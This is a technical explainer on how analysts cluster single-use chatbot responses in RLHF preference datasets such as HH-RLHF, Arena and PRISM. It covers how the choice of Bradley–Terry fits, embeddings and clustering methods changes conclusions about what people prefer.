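# How clustering responses changes the conclusions drawn from preference data

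## Why responses judged only once must be clustered

Preference data record which of two language model responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better. Developers use these data to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model, called the reward model, learns from many thousands of these choices to predict which responses people will favour, and developers then use its predictions to train the chatbot. Researchers also study the data to learn what people like in a response, such as whether they prefer bulleted lists to plain paragraphs or confident advice to cautious advice.

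In much of the available preference data, each response appears in only one comparison, so analysts can't rank individual responses and see what the top ones have in common. They therefore sort responses into clusters, treat each cluster as a single item, and see which clusters win. The analysts choose these clusters, which the annotators never see, and a different choice can lead to a different conclusion about what people prefer.

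### What one comparison contains

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and one annotator's choice between them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, a standard public dataset of such comparisons (HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless"). A crowdworker typed a message into a chat window, received two responses, sometimes from one model and sometimes from two, and picked one to continue with. That response became part of the conversation, the worker wrote a follow-up, and two new responses appeared. This process repeated, giving about four comparisons per conversation.

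In this procedure, crowdworkers judge each response only once, because the model writes two new responses for every comparison. The result of that one comparison is weak evidence of the response's quality, since Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time.

### From choices to scores

The usual tool for turning comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item $i$ a number $r_i$ and sets the chance that item $a$ beats item $b$ at

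$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_a-r_b))}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 95%. Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed results most probable. Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

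A simpler summary than a fitted model is the average win rate, the chance that an item beats an opponent drawn from some stated mix of items. Voting theorists call it the Borda score. If every item is free to take any score, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank the items in the same order as their average win rates against the sampled mix of opponents. This is because, at the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each item equals the item's true one, and the predicted rate rises with the score, so an item with a higher win rate must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this result and its long history of rediscovery. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives a version with the same order for fits that penalize large scores.

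A response's win rate depends on the mix of opponents sampled. Suppose annotators compare three responses to one prompt and prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. If opponents are drawn equally from all three, and a response's match against itself counts as half a win, B comes first with 60%, ahead of A with about 57%, although A beats B head to head. If B instead makes up 60% of the opponents and A and C 20% each, A rises to 58% and B falls to 56%, so A comes first even though the annotators' preferences are the same.

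The theorem describes an idealized case with a single prompt, exactly known preference probabilities, and the same mix of opponents for every item. Data with responses judged only once is very far from that case.

### A thousand separate links

In a comparison graph, each item is a point and each comparison is a link between two points. Fang and colleagues explain that the graph must be connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons leads from any item to any other. Otherwise, the data cannot fix all the scores relative to one another. Ford proved in 1957 that finite scores also require that, however the items are split into two groups, each group contains an item that beat one in the other. An item that has won all its comparisons violates this condition, and it has no finite score because raising its score always improves the fit.

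Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 comparisons of single-use responses. That makes 2,000 points and 1,000 links, and no two links touch.

Within a pair, the probability of the observed result rises towards 1 as the winner's lead grows but never reaches it, so a larger lead always fits better and there is no best lead to report. Between pairs, there are no data at all. Adding 10 to the scores of both responses in one pair leaves the model's fit to every observed comparison unchanged. A connected graph leaves one such arbitrary constant for the whole dataset, which is harmless. This graph leaves 1,000 of them, so the data cannot show whether the winner of pair 17 is better than the loser of pair 403.

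The standard fix for scores that grow without bound is to penalize large ones. Here the penalty makes the scores finite, but they still show only which responses won and which lost. With a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared scores, the fit solves the same optimization problem for every pair, so every winner scores $+c$ and every loser $-c$. When $\lambda = 0.1$, $c$ is about 1.06, so 1,000 responses tie at 1.06 and the other 1,000 tie at −1.06.

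Collecting more comparisons of this kind does not connect the responses. Connecting 2,000 responses takes at least 1,999 comparisons, but each new comparison adds two new responses. Arena (formerly LMArena), a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, had gathered more than 82 million votes by mid-2026. If every vote compares two newly written responses, those votes form more than 82 million separate pairs.

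### How clusters join the links

Clustering repairs the graph by merging points. Suppose an analyst goes through the 2,000 responses and sorts them into bulleted lists, plain paragraphs, and replies that ask a clarifying question. In 200 of the 1,000 comparisons, both responses turn out to belong to the same cluster. The other 800 come out as follows (the numbers are invented, and chosen so that the model fits them exactly):

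| Pairing | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List against paragraph | 300 | Lists win 180 (60%) |
| List against question | 200 | Lists win 150 (75%) |
| Paragraph against question | 300 | Paragraphs win 200 (67%) |

The graph now has three points instead of 2,000, with hundreds of links between each pair and wins in both directions. The scores are therefore finite, and they are fixed except for a constant that can be added to all of them without changing the differences between them. If clarifying questions are set at 0, paragraphs score 0.69 and lists score 1.10, so the analyst can report that people prefer lists.

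The 200 comparisons within clusters don't affect the fitted scores. Both responses in such a comparison have the same score, so the model gives each a 50% chance of winning whatever that score is. The analyst's choice of clusters has therefore removed a fifth of the annotators' work from the analysis. The whole analysis fails at the extremes. With one cluster, all 1,000 comparisons drop out, and with 2,000 clusters of one response each, the comparisons are again separate links with no responses in common.

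Clustering makes the scores possible by assuming that all lists are interchangeable and share a single score, without any new measurements. This assumption has to cover different prompts. When each prompt has only two responses, clusters confined to one prompt would hold one or two responses each and wouldn't connect comparisons from different prompts. So a list that answers a request for a recipe is treated as the same item as a list that answers someone whose father has just died. If people like the first and hate the second, the fitted score mixes the two reactions.

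Responses also face different opponents, because each is compared with whatever else the system generated for that prompt. In the table, 60% of lists' comparisons with other clusters were against paragraphs, while paragraphs' comparisons were split equally between lists and questions. Raw win rates (66% for lists, 53% for paragraphs, 30% for questions) therefore reflect both the quality of a cluster and the strength of its opponents. Bradley–Terry scores correct for the strength of opponents, but only to the extent that one score per cluster describes people's choices.

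### Why leaderboards do not have this problem

The same votes can support a well-behaved analysis if the items being ranked are different. Procaccia and colleagues point out that the items ranked in RLHF could be answers, questions paired with their answers, or the models that wrote the answers. Leaderboards rank models, and each model is compared many times. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) compares leaderboards with reward modelling. In the chatbot leaderboard it cites, 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In reward modelling, $N$ responses typically come with $N/2$ comparisons, whereas scoring $N$ items separately theoretically takes on the order of $N \log N$. For 2,000 responses, that means 1,000 comparisons when very roughly 15,000 are needed.

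Even tens of thousands of votes per model can be too few to rank two close models. In early September 2026, the top two entries on Arena's overall text ranking had 27,189 and 72,099 votes, with scores of 1507 ± 5 and 1505 ± 4, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. On the usual Elo scale, a two-point gap means the leader wins about 50.3% of the time, a difference too small for these votes to establish which model is ahead.

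A leaderboard already clusters responses by the model that wrote them. People rarely notice this because the data includes the model's name, so the analyst seems to have no decision to make. But some entries have suffixes such as "high" and "max", which means someone had to decide to treat a model at each setting as a separate item. Responses don't come with comparable labels for style or content.

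### How reward models manage

Reward models work even though they train on the disconnected data, because they compute each score from the response's text instead of fitting a separate score for each response. In practice, the model first converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar texts lie close together, and then uses a neural network to turn those numbers into a score.

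The simplest version, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace to a 1973 paper by Springall, makes the score a weighted sum of features, $r = \beta \cdot x$. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta\cdot(x_a-x_b))},$$

which is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. If $x$ holds a word count and a count of bullet points, the model has two numbers to estimate, and 1,000 comparisons are plenty. Every comparison bears on the same $\beta$, so a choice between two answers about tax law helps to score an answer about gardening. The model can also score a response that no annotator has ever seen.

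A cluster label is the crudest feature of this kind. Let $x$ be a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the response's cluster. Then $\beta \cdot x$ is that cluster's coefficient, and the regression is the Bradley–Terry model with clusters as items. A label treats two responses as either the same or completely unrelated, whereas an embedding can represent degrees of similarity. People still use clusters, even though analysis by features is often the better choice, because the result can be stated in a sentence.

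Sharing information between responses can produce wrong rankings, whether the features are fine or crude. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and co-authors that when scores are linear in fixed features, there are populations of annotators for which the fit ranks one response above another that every annotator prefers. This could happen with clusters if, for example, responses are grouped by format and lists win overall. A sloppy list would then score above an excellent paragraph that everybody prefers.

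The size of a preference also comes entirely from sharing information across comparisons, because a binary choice records only which response won. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) observes that standard RLHF therefore has to learn how strong a preference is from how the model generalizes between comparisons. Similarly, lists' lead of about 0.41 over paragraphs in the invented table reflects a 180 to 120 split among choices about different texts on different subjects. The lead would be the same whether most annotators cared a great deal or hardly at all.

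### Which public datasets have single-use responses

In HH-RLHF, each response was judged only once. According to the 2022 paper on the dataset, 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons came from an early model. Another 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons came from a system that generated several candidates (most often 16) and selected among them with a preference model. A further 22,000 helpfulness comparisons came from later models trained on feedback. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *REAL*, likewise treat HH-RLHF as the classic case of one response pair per prompt. They contrast it with SHP-2, a collection of Reddit posts that each have several replies, with each reply scored by many readers' votes. An analyst of SHP-2 can compare replies within a post without clustering them.

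In HH-RLHF, a winning response reappears only as part of the conversation that leads to the next choice, where nobody judges it again. Successive comparisons in a conversation therefore share most of their context and are not independent. HH-RLHF also excludes comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference. This presumably removed many pairs of near-identical responses, so the remaining opponents are not a random sample of what the models wrote. Selecting among 16 candidates also shifts the mix towards responses that a preference model already scored highly. Because average win rates depend on the mix, cluster scores may differ between the early and later parts of the dataset even if people's tastes stayed the same. The direction of the choice also varies, since workers in the harmlessness part tried to provoke the model and picked the *more* harmful response.

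Responses in the LMArena releases are also, in practice, nearly always judged only once. LMArena (2025) describes a table of 140,000 conversations in which each row holds one vote between two models. After a vote, the site draws a new pair of models and gives them the winning response as context (after a tie, each new model receives its own side's previous response). About 70% of votes are the first in their session, and the longest session has 118 votes. The catalogue entry for the same data, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, lists 128,287 items and 53 models and describes prompts as "almost never reused across pairs". The average model therefore receives roughly 4,800 judgements and the average response receives one. An earlier Arena release, with 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023, also records two model names, two conversations and one vote per row. Since the vote covers each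 side's full conversation, the text to be clustered may be longer than a single response. Unlike HH-RLHF, the 2025 release keeps ties, and it also keeps votes that both answers were bad, so the analyst must decide how to handle them.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 models. The opening prompt drew up to four responses from different models, and the participant rated each on a slider, which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Turning four ratings into pairwise choices gives six comparisons, with each response in three of them, so these opening responses are not strictly single-use. But the comparison graph still consists of unconnected groups, with four responses in each instead of the two in HH-RLHF. The comparisons in a group also come from one person's ratings,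 so they all agree with a single ranking, and an unpenalized fit again sends the top response's score to infinity.

After the opening turn, PRISM looks much more like HH-RLHF. The highest-rated model continues the conversation and writes two responses per turn, each of which is judged only once. Kirk and colleagues found these responses more similar to each other in style and content than the opening ones, so clustering by style or content is likely to put both responses from many pairs in the same cluster and lose the comparison. The slider ratings could be used without the graph, because 80 on one prompt and 60 on another are at least on the same scale. But this assumes that different people mean the same thing by 80, and Kirk and colleagues caution that such ratings are less comparable between people than simple orderings are.

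### The proposal to rank "meta-alternatives"

Procaccia and colleagues explicitly argued for clustering in January 2025, in the discussion at the end of a mostly theoretical paper. Their theorems concern how adding near-duplicate responses to the data affects a reward function, and they assume many comparisons between every pair of items. The researchers concede that this assumption may be unrealistic when a language model writes the responses, since each response would then appear in only one comparison. Each response also appeared only once in their own experiment, in which a model wrote descriptions of Paris. They suggest clustering the responses by common features and treating each cluster as a "meta-alternative", an item with enough comparisons for the theory to be of some use.

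They did not test it. They also warned that the problem with near-duplicates could recur among meta-alternatives, since two of these can be nearly the same. They left for future work how different clustering schemes affect the results, both for the standard fit and for their modified version, which gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others.

The modified version does not avoid that question either. All three returned to it in June 2026 as co-authors of the survey by Halpern and colleagues, which notes that the method's guarantee holds only once somebody has chosen an embedding and a distance measure. The task of detecting duplicates then becomes one of "specifying when responses count as close".

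## Choosing what to cluster on

What the analyst gives the clustering algorithm affects which responses are grouped together and what kind of conclusion the clusters can support. For example, a response might use a bulleted list of warnings to decline to tell someone how much of a painkiller they can safely take. It could be grouped with other answers about medicine, other refusals, other bulleted lists, or other answers that cautious readers like.

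| What the analyst clusters | What tends to land together | What a ranking can be about |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Requests on the same subject or task | Which models do well at which tasks |
| The response, in an ordinary embedding | Responses on the same subject | Very little, since both rivals usually share a cluster |
| The response, in a style embedding | Similar grammar, register or author | Style of writing |
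| A machine-written description of the response | Whatever the description mentions | Tone, format, or another chosen property |
| An embedding trained on preferences | Texts that the same people endorse, or that tend to win | Stance, or overall quality |

Prompts are the easiest to cluster. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (2026) embedded the prompts from a set of preference comparisons, grouped them into 30 task types using k-means, which assigns each text to the nearest of k cluster centres, and merged the smallest types into their neighbours. An analyst can then work out which models win on which tasks. But both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so if they inherit its cluster, no comparison is between clusters, and the clusters can't be used to rank kinds of response. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) instead sorted 115 active Arena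 users into three groups by the writing style of their prompts. Groups like these may help explain why people favour different models, but they don't rank kinds of response either.

### Why ordinary embeddings sort by subject

The alternative is to cluster on embeddings of the responses themselves. General-purpose embedding models learn mainly from tasks such as search, where a good model places texts about the same topic close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones.

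Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected responses from 25 models to 100 open-ended prompts. Responses from different models to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, against 0.1 to 0.2 for responses paired at random, and the researchers concluded that models were converging on the same ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, suspected that much of this similarity came from answering the same prompt. They had a language model sort responses by their core idea and then compared only responses with different ideas, such as one describing time as a river and one describing it as a thief. The median similarity was still 0.70. Responses to different prompts scored about 0.11, whether they came from the same model (0.111) or from two different models (0.109).

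Human writing follows a similar pattern. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.657 between people's answers to the same prompts, compared with 0.857 between repeated answers from one model.

These numbers explain what k-means does with a large set of responses. It looks for clusters with small squared distances inside them, and for embeddings of length 1 the squared distance between two texts is

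$$\lVert x_a - x_b\rVert^2 = 2(1-\cos(x_a,x_b)).$$

Two responses to unrelated prompts are therefore about 1.78 apart, while two responses that give different ideas for the same prompt are about 0.60 apart. With thousands of prompts and a few dozen clusters, the algorithm reduces the distances within clusters far more by separating subjects than by separating different answers to the same question.

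Subject is also a poor predictor of which response was chosen. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that in HH-RLHF, chosen and rejected responses are both similar to their prompts, with nearly identical distributions of similarity.

A ranking of subject clusters would be hard to interpret because no annotator chose between medicine and cooking as subjects. If the medicine cluster ranks above the cooking cluster, the result must come from borderline prompts, perhaps a question about diet that one model answered with cholesterol figures and the other with recipes.

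### The comparisons that drop out

Suppose an analyst clusters the responses from 100,000 comparisons, and in 80,000 of them both responses fall in the same cluster. Only the other 20,000 comparisons can be used to rank the clusters.

Those 20,000 comparisons over-represent pairs of very different responses, because a comparison is kept only if its two responses fall in different clusters. Refusals are the clearest case. "I can't help with that" reads much the same whatever the subject, so refusals tend to be clustered together, apart from answers. If 5,000 of the original 100,000 comparisons pair a refusal with an answer, and 4,500 of those cross clusters, such pairs make up 5% of the original data but 22.5% of the comparisons behind the ranking. An analyst who reads the ranking as a summary of what people like in general will give far too much weight to how they feel about refusals.

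Random pairing gives a benchmark for judging whether the loss is unusual. If responses were paired at random and the k clusters were of equal size, 1/k of comparisons would fall within a cluster, because the second response would have a 1/k chance of being in the same cluster as the first. With 10 clusters that is 10%, so an observed 80% is eight times the benchmark and strongly suggests that the clusters reflect something the two responses share, most likely their subject. For clusters of unequal size, the benchmark is the sum of their squared shares. Clusters holding 50%, 30% and 20% of responses would give 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38%.

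The share can also fall below the benchmark. In the earlier invented example of lists, paragraphs and clarifying questions, 20% of comparisons were between responses in the same cluster, while three equal clusters would give 33%. The two responses in a comparison therefore differed in format more often than they would by chance.

Researchers sometimes deliberately pair responses from different clusters. *TaP* (2025) collected answers from 65 models for each prompt, enough for 2,080 possible pairs. It clustered the answers into five groups and kept one from each, leaving 10 pairs. This saves annotation work, but annotators no longer compare closely matched answers. Because each prompt's answers were clustered separately, an analyst who later clusters the whole dataset by subject could still put all five answers in the same cluster.

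### What finer clusters bring back

Splitting a cluster can turn within-cluster comparisons into usable ones. It can't do the reverse as long as every new cluster lies inside an old one. (Running k-means again with a larger k gives no such guarantee, so some comparisons may drop out as others return.)

Bringing back discarded comparisons can change the conclusion. Continuing the example, suppose refusals win only 20% of their 4,500 surviving comparisons, and the analyst reports that people dislike caution. Suppose also that 15,000 of the discarded comparisons were between an answer with a safety warning and one without, and that the answers with warnings won 60% of the time. Splitting the answers by whether they contain a warning brings all 15,000 back. The more cautious response has now won 9,900 of 19,500 comparisons, or 51%, and the sensible conclusion from the same annotator choices is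 that people dislike refusals but like warnings. Comparisons with refusals also fall from 22.5% of the usable sample to about 13%.

This worked because the split followed a difference that mattered to readers. Finer clusters of ordinary embeddings may instead follow wording. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, and a language model that labelled the 750 responses found a river in 80.5% of them. Yet one clustering method found between 22 and 41 clusters in the embeddings for each of twelve topics, including time. It presumably put many of the river metaphors in different clusters because the models phrased them differently. An analyst who ranked those clusters would have plenty of usable comparisons, but might learn only which phrasing of the river metaphor people liked.

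### Taking the subject out

An analyst can ask a language model to describe each response without mentioning its subject, for instance "declines politely and suggests an alternative", and then cluster the descriptions. This puts a refusal about medicine in the same cluster as a refusal about law, and it can put the two answers to a prompt in different clusters. The clusters reflect only what the model was asked to describe, so if the instructions mention only tone, the clusters can't show that people prefer tables.

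The information given to the describing model also matters. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), a model proposes principles that could explain why one response beat another. The researchers embed and cluster these principles, then keep one per cluster, so the clusters contain explanations of choices instead of responses. (*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) adapts the method to cluster the differences between the two responses' embeddings.) In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, the model is shown which response won, so a cluster of proposed explanations is weak evidence about preferences until someone checks it. The researchers do this by testing whether each principle helps a language model reproduce the annotators' choices. Analysts who want to rank clusters of described responses are safer hiding the votes from the model that writes the descriptions.

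Another approach builds the chosen property into the embedding. Yamada and Zhang (2025), in *Out-of-the-Box Conditional Text Embeddings from Large Language Models*, ask a model to express a text in one word in terms of a named aspect, and use its internal state at that point as the embedding. They clustered the same Amazon reviews by product category and by rating, and scored the results by V-measure, which runs from 0 (the clusters carry no information about the true labels) to 100 (an exact match). With one version of Llama 3, the method scored 30.5 for category and 34.1 for rating, while a standard embedding with no named aspect scored 16.7 and 4.2. Naming a different aspect can therefore produce quite different clusters from the same texts, though neither set matched the true labels closely. Yamada and Zhang also gave the algorithm the right number of clusters and used labelled reviews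 to choose the wording of the aspect, which an analyst of preference data usually could not do.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives analysts more control over which properties of the texts determine the clusters. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate features, about 61,500 of which have readable labels in this case. To cluster by tone, the analyst keeps only the features whose labels relate to tone and groups texts by which of these they share. A sceptical reader can inspect the list of features used, which an ordinary embedding doesn't provide.

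Subject can also come out by subtraction, provided the analyst has labels for it. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, found that when they clustered congressional bill summaries together with senators' tweets, some clusters held mostly one kind of text. They removed the source with a method called linear erasure. Given embeddings $X$ and a label $C$, it finds the projection $P$ that solves

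$$\min_P \; \mathbb{E}\lVert PX-X\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(PX,C)=0.$$

The constraint removes every linear trace of the label, and the minimization changes the embeddings as little as possible. On a mixture of bills and newspaper articles, erasing the source made clusters match policy topics better for all ten embedding models tested. For the best model, the share of texts belonging to their cluster's main topic rose from 38% to 55%.

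For preference data, the erased label could be the subject of the prompt, which would give tone and format more influence on what remains. Fan and colleagues didn't test this use. They note that in their own, the projection can distort the content of interest when that content is correlated with the erased label, and the same risk applies here. Refusals are concentrated in dangerous subjects, so erasing the subject would probably erase part of what makes a refusal recognizable.

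### Embeddings of style

Some embedding models are designed to capture how a text is written. They are typically trained to place texts by the same author close together and texts by different authors far apart. Since authors tend to return to the same topics, a model can do this partly by recognizing the topic. A model called CISR is therefore trained on texts by the same author about different topics, and StyleDistance is trained on synthetic examples designed to separate style from topic.

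*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) tested 40 models on 96 datasets. STAR, a model trained on authorship, had the best V-measure, 26, for clustering texts by labels such as author or register. StyleDistance scored 18, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which ranks near the top of the standard benchmark for ordinary embeddings, scored under 3.

The order changed on a harder test, in which the model had to match texts by style while ignoring a decoy on the same subject. StyleDistance was right 44% of the time, CISR 32% and STAR only 14%. StyleDistance had trained on two of the eleven datasets in this test, and without them its lead over CISR falls to about two points. For single-use responses, the decoy test is more relevant because the rival response is always on the same subject. Gârbacea and colleagues grouped Arena users with a style embedding called LISA, which scored 7% on this test,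 so their groups may partly reflect what people asked about.

A good style embedding would let an analyst ask whether people prefer formal to chatty answers across all subjects at once, and would keep many comparisons that ordinary embeddings lose. But most of the benchmark's datasets concern the habits of human authors, and it is unclear how well style embeddings would detect bullet points or hedging in chatbot answers. An embedding that recognizes authors may also group responses by the model that wrote them. Comparing clusters would then roughly amount to ranking the models, and a style might win because the model that uses it gets more facts right.

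Researchers have also struggled to separate style from content. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes an attempt to split the embeddings of news headlines into a content part and a style part. The style part mostly captured grammatical structure. For example, it matched a headline about Whoopi Goldberg urging fans to look for jobs with one about critics advising student protesters to get a scholarship. In *Content vs. Form* (2026), style measures and content embeddings contained much of the same information about writing scores, partly because subtle ideas need precise language. A cluster of precisely worded answers may therefore win as much because of its content as its style.

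### Embeddings trained on preferences

Two texts can share a subject and style but take opposite sides. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) wanted embedding distances to reflect whether a person would agree with a text. They worked with online deliberation platforms, where people write their opinions and vote on statements, many written by other participants.

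Blair and colleagues give the example of a comment that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. Changing two words reverses the opinion, but an ordinary embedding gives the reversed comment a similarity of 0.87 to the original, compared with 0.82 for a paraphrase that keeps the opinion. They built 875 triplets of this kind, each with an original text, a match with the same stance in new words, and a distractor with the opposite stance in similar words. The best of four ordinary embeddings placed the match closer to the original in 48% of triplets, and the other three did so in 6% to 27%. On triplets taken from participants' real votes, the same four were right 58% to 65% of the time. The researchers infer that ordinary embeddings predict agreement mainly because people who agree tend to use similar words.

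Their explanation splits each embedding into a part that carries stance and a part that carries everything else. For a person's text $a$, a statement $p$ that the person prefers, and another statement $n$,

$$\cos(a,p)-\cos(a,n) = \Delta_S + \Delta_T,$$

where $\Delta_S$ is the contribution of stance and $\Delta_T$ that of wording, style and the rest. Cosine similarity gives both terms a weight of 1. In the hard triplets, $\Delta_T$ favours the wrong statement. The researchers prove that on such triplets any weight on $\Delta_T$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1 gives a lower Bradley–Terry loss than cosine's weight of 1, so training on them should teach the model to rely less on wording.

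To produce training data, one language model wrote opinions on 2,000 political and social issues, and another rewrote them as matches and distractors. Training the best ordinary embedding model on only 750 triplets, for 46 steps, raised its accuracy from 48% to 80% on the hard triplets and from 65.2% to 68.6% on real votes. Where votes on a topic were available, a simpler method did better, reaching 77.6% on real votes. The researchers left the embedding model unchanged and learned a linear map from its output to 20 numbers, fitted so that people lie close to the statements they approve.

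They then tested whether the new embeddings produce better clusters. They took three political discussions on the platform Remesh, each with just under 300 participants, and averaged the embeddings of each person's comments. They used k-means to sort the people into 3, 5, 8 or 10 clusters, then compared each person's approval rate for comments from their own cluster with their rate for comments from other clusters. The table gives the gap in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

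| Discussion | Clusters | Ordinary embedding | Tuned embedding | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus protests | 3 | 9.7 | 11.1 | 9.5 |
| | 5 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| | 8 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| | 10 | 8.8 | 10.4 | 10.7 |
| Foreign intervention | 3 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 10.1 |
| | 5 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 11.4 |
| | 8 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| | 10 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| Right to assemble | 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| | 5 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
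| | 8 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| | 10 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

When the researchers shuffled the cluster labels 50 times per run, the gap never exceeded half a point in either direction. The ordinary embedding's average gap is 5.6 points, so even it finds groups of people who agree with one another more than chance would produce. The tuned embedding's average gap is 6.7 points, an advantage of 1.1 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.8). The projection's average gap is 6.6 points, an advantage of 1.0, but the interval is −1.3 to 3.1, so the true advantage could easily be zero.

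These gains are small, and the evidence for them is probably weaker than the interval suggests, because the twelve rows reuse the same three groups of people. The best embedding also depends on the number of clusters. On foreign intervention, the projection has by far the largest gap with 5 clusters but almost no gap with 8.

The test clusters participants by the comments they wrote, and each cluster is a group of people who tend to approve of one another's comments. The result therefore doesn't show which chatbot responses people prefer, or that clusters of responses would become more coherent in the same way. The method might still be able to separate two answers that discuss the same question in similar words but reach opposite conclusions. Ordinary embeddings would tend to put both in one cluster and lose the comparison. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) also supports this concern. It tried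 to imitate survey answers with simulated people, and found that clustering 1,000 personas by their text to choose 300 gave no stronger baseline. It notes that clusters of similar text tend to average away minority preferences.

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) fed chosen and rejected chatbot responses to language models and recorded the models' internal activity. The two sets mostly overlapped but had distinct centres, which merged when the researchers shuffled the labels. Averaging over the prompt as well as the response made the two sets indistinguishable, so embedding the whole conversation can hide the difference between them. On HH-RLHF, a simple classifier trained on 500 labelled pairs identified the chosen response 57% to 62% of the time, close to the roughly 63% agreement among people.

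Clusters built on such a signal would separate responses that tend to win from responses that tend to lose, but wouldn't show what the winners have in common. Ranking the clusters would also be circular if it used the same votes that trained the representation, so an analyst needs to set aside some comparisons for the ranking. Even then, the result depends on which model supplies the representation. On PRISM, whose participants come from many countries, Galatolo and Beloucif found distinct centres in a model with only its initial training, but the separation shrank or disappeared in the version its developers had tuned to other people's preferences.

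## Choosing a clustering method and the number of clusters

The same embeddings can yield a handful of clusters or several hundred, depending on the algorithm and its settings. The number of clusters differs widely across studies of Arena data. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, found 600 clusters of prompts, while *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* used 30. Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic*, sorted whole conversations into 29. All three used the clusters to compare models. The choice of algorithm and settings matters more when an analyst clusters responses, because the clusters themselves are then the items being ranked.

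### K-means

In k-means, the analyst sets the number of clusters, k, in advance. The algorithm picks k starting centres, assigns every response to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its responses, and repeats the last two steps until the centres hardly move. Each round lowers the total squared distance between responses and their centres.

Every response ends up in a cluster, however unusual it is, and rare kinds of response tend to disappear into larger clusters. Suppose 100 refusals each lie at a squared distance of about 1 from the centre of their cluster. Giving them their own centre lowers the total squared distance by roughly 100 at best. Using that centre to split a group of 10,000 ordinary answers lowers the total by 200 if it reduces each answer's squared distance by 0.02. The split lowers the total more, so the refusals stay where they are, even if readers care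 far more about refusals than about the difference between the two halves of the group.

Raising k can separate out rare types of request, but it also produces small clusters that an analyst may want to merge into their neighbours, as *Task-Aware Delegation Cues* did. Merging avoids clusters with too few examples, but it also hides any rare type that the algorithm had isolated.

The result also depends on the starting centres. The scikit-learn user guide, *Clustering*, explains that k-means always settles on a solution, which may be better than similar solutions without being the best overall. Users therefore run it several times from different starts and keep the run with the lowest total. The results are repeatable only if the starting centres are fixed as well as k, although Compton (2025), in *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models*, treats k-means as repeatable once k is set. Keeping only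 the best run also hides whether another run had nearly the same total but divided the responses differently. If one did, the data give little reason to prefer either.

### Agglomerative clustering

Agglomerative clustering starts with every response in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The analyst controls granularity by deciding when to stop, either at a chosen number of clusters or when the closest two are more than a chosen distance apart.

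Agglomerative methods differ in how they define the "closest" pair of clusters. Ward's method merges the pair that adds least to the total squared distance within clusters, which is much the same objective as that of k-means. Single linkage uses only the distance between the two nearest members of each pair of clusters. According to scikit-learn, agglomerative methods have a "rich get richer" tendency that leads to uneven cluster sizes, which are most uneven with single linkage and least uneven with Ward's method. An analyst who uses single linkage to form 20 clusters may get one that holds nearly all the responses and 19 that hold a few each. Almost every comparison would then be between two responses in the largest cluster and would drop out of the ranking.

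In agglomerative clustering, outliers usually merge late, so they show up as tiny clusters that the analyst can inspect. The method has no random starting points, so the same data give the same sequence of merges unless some distances tie.

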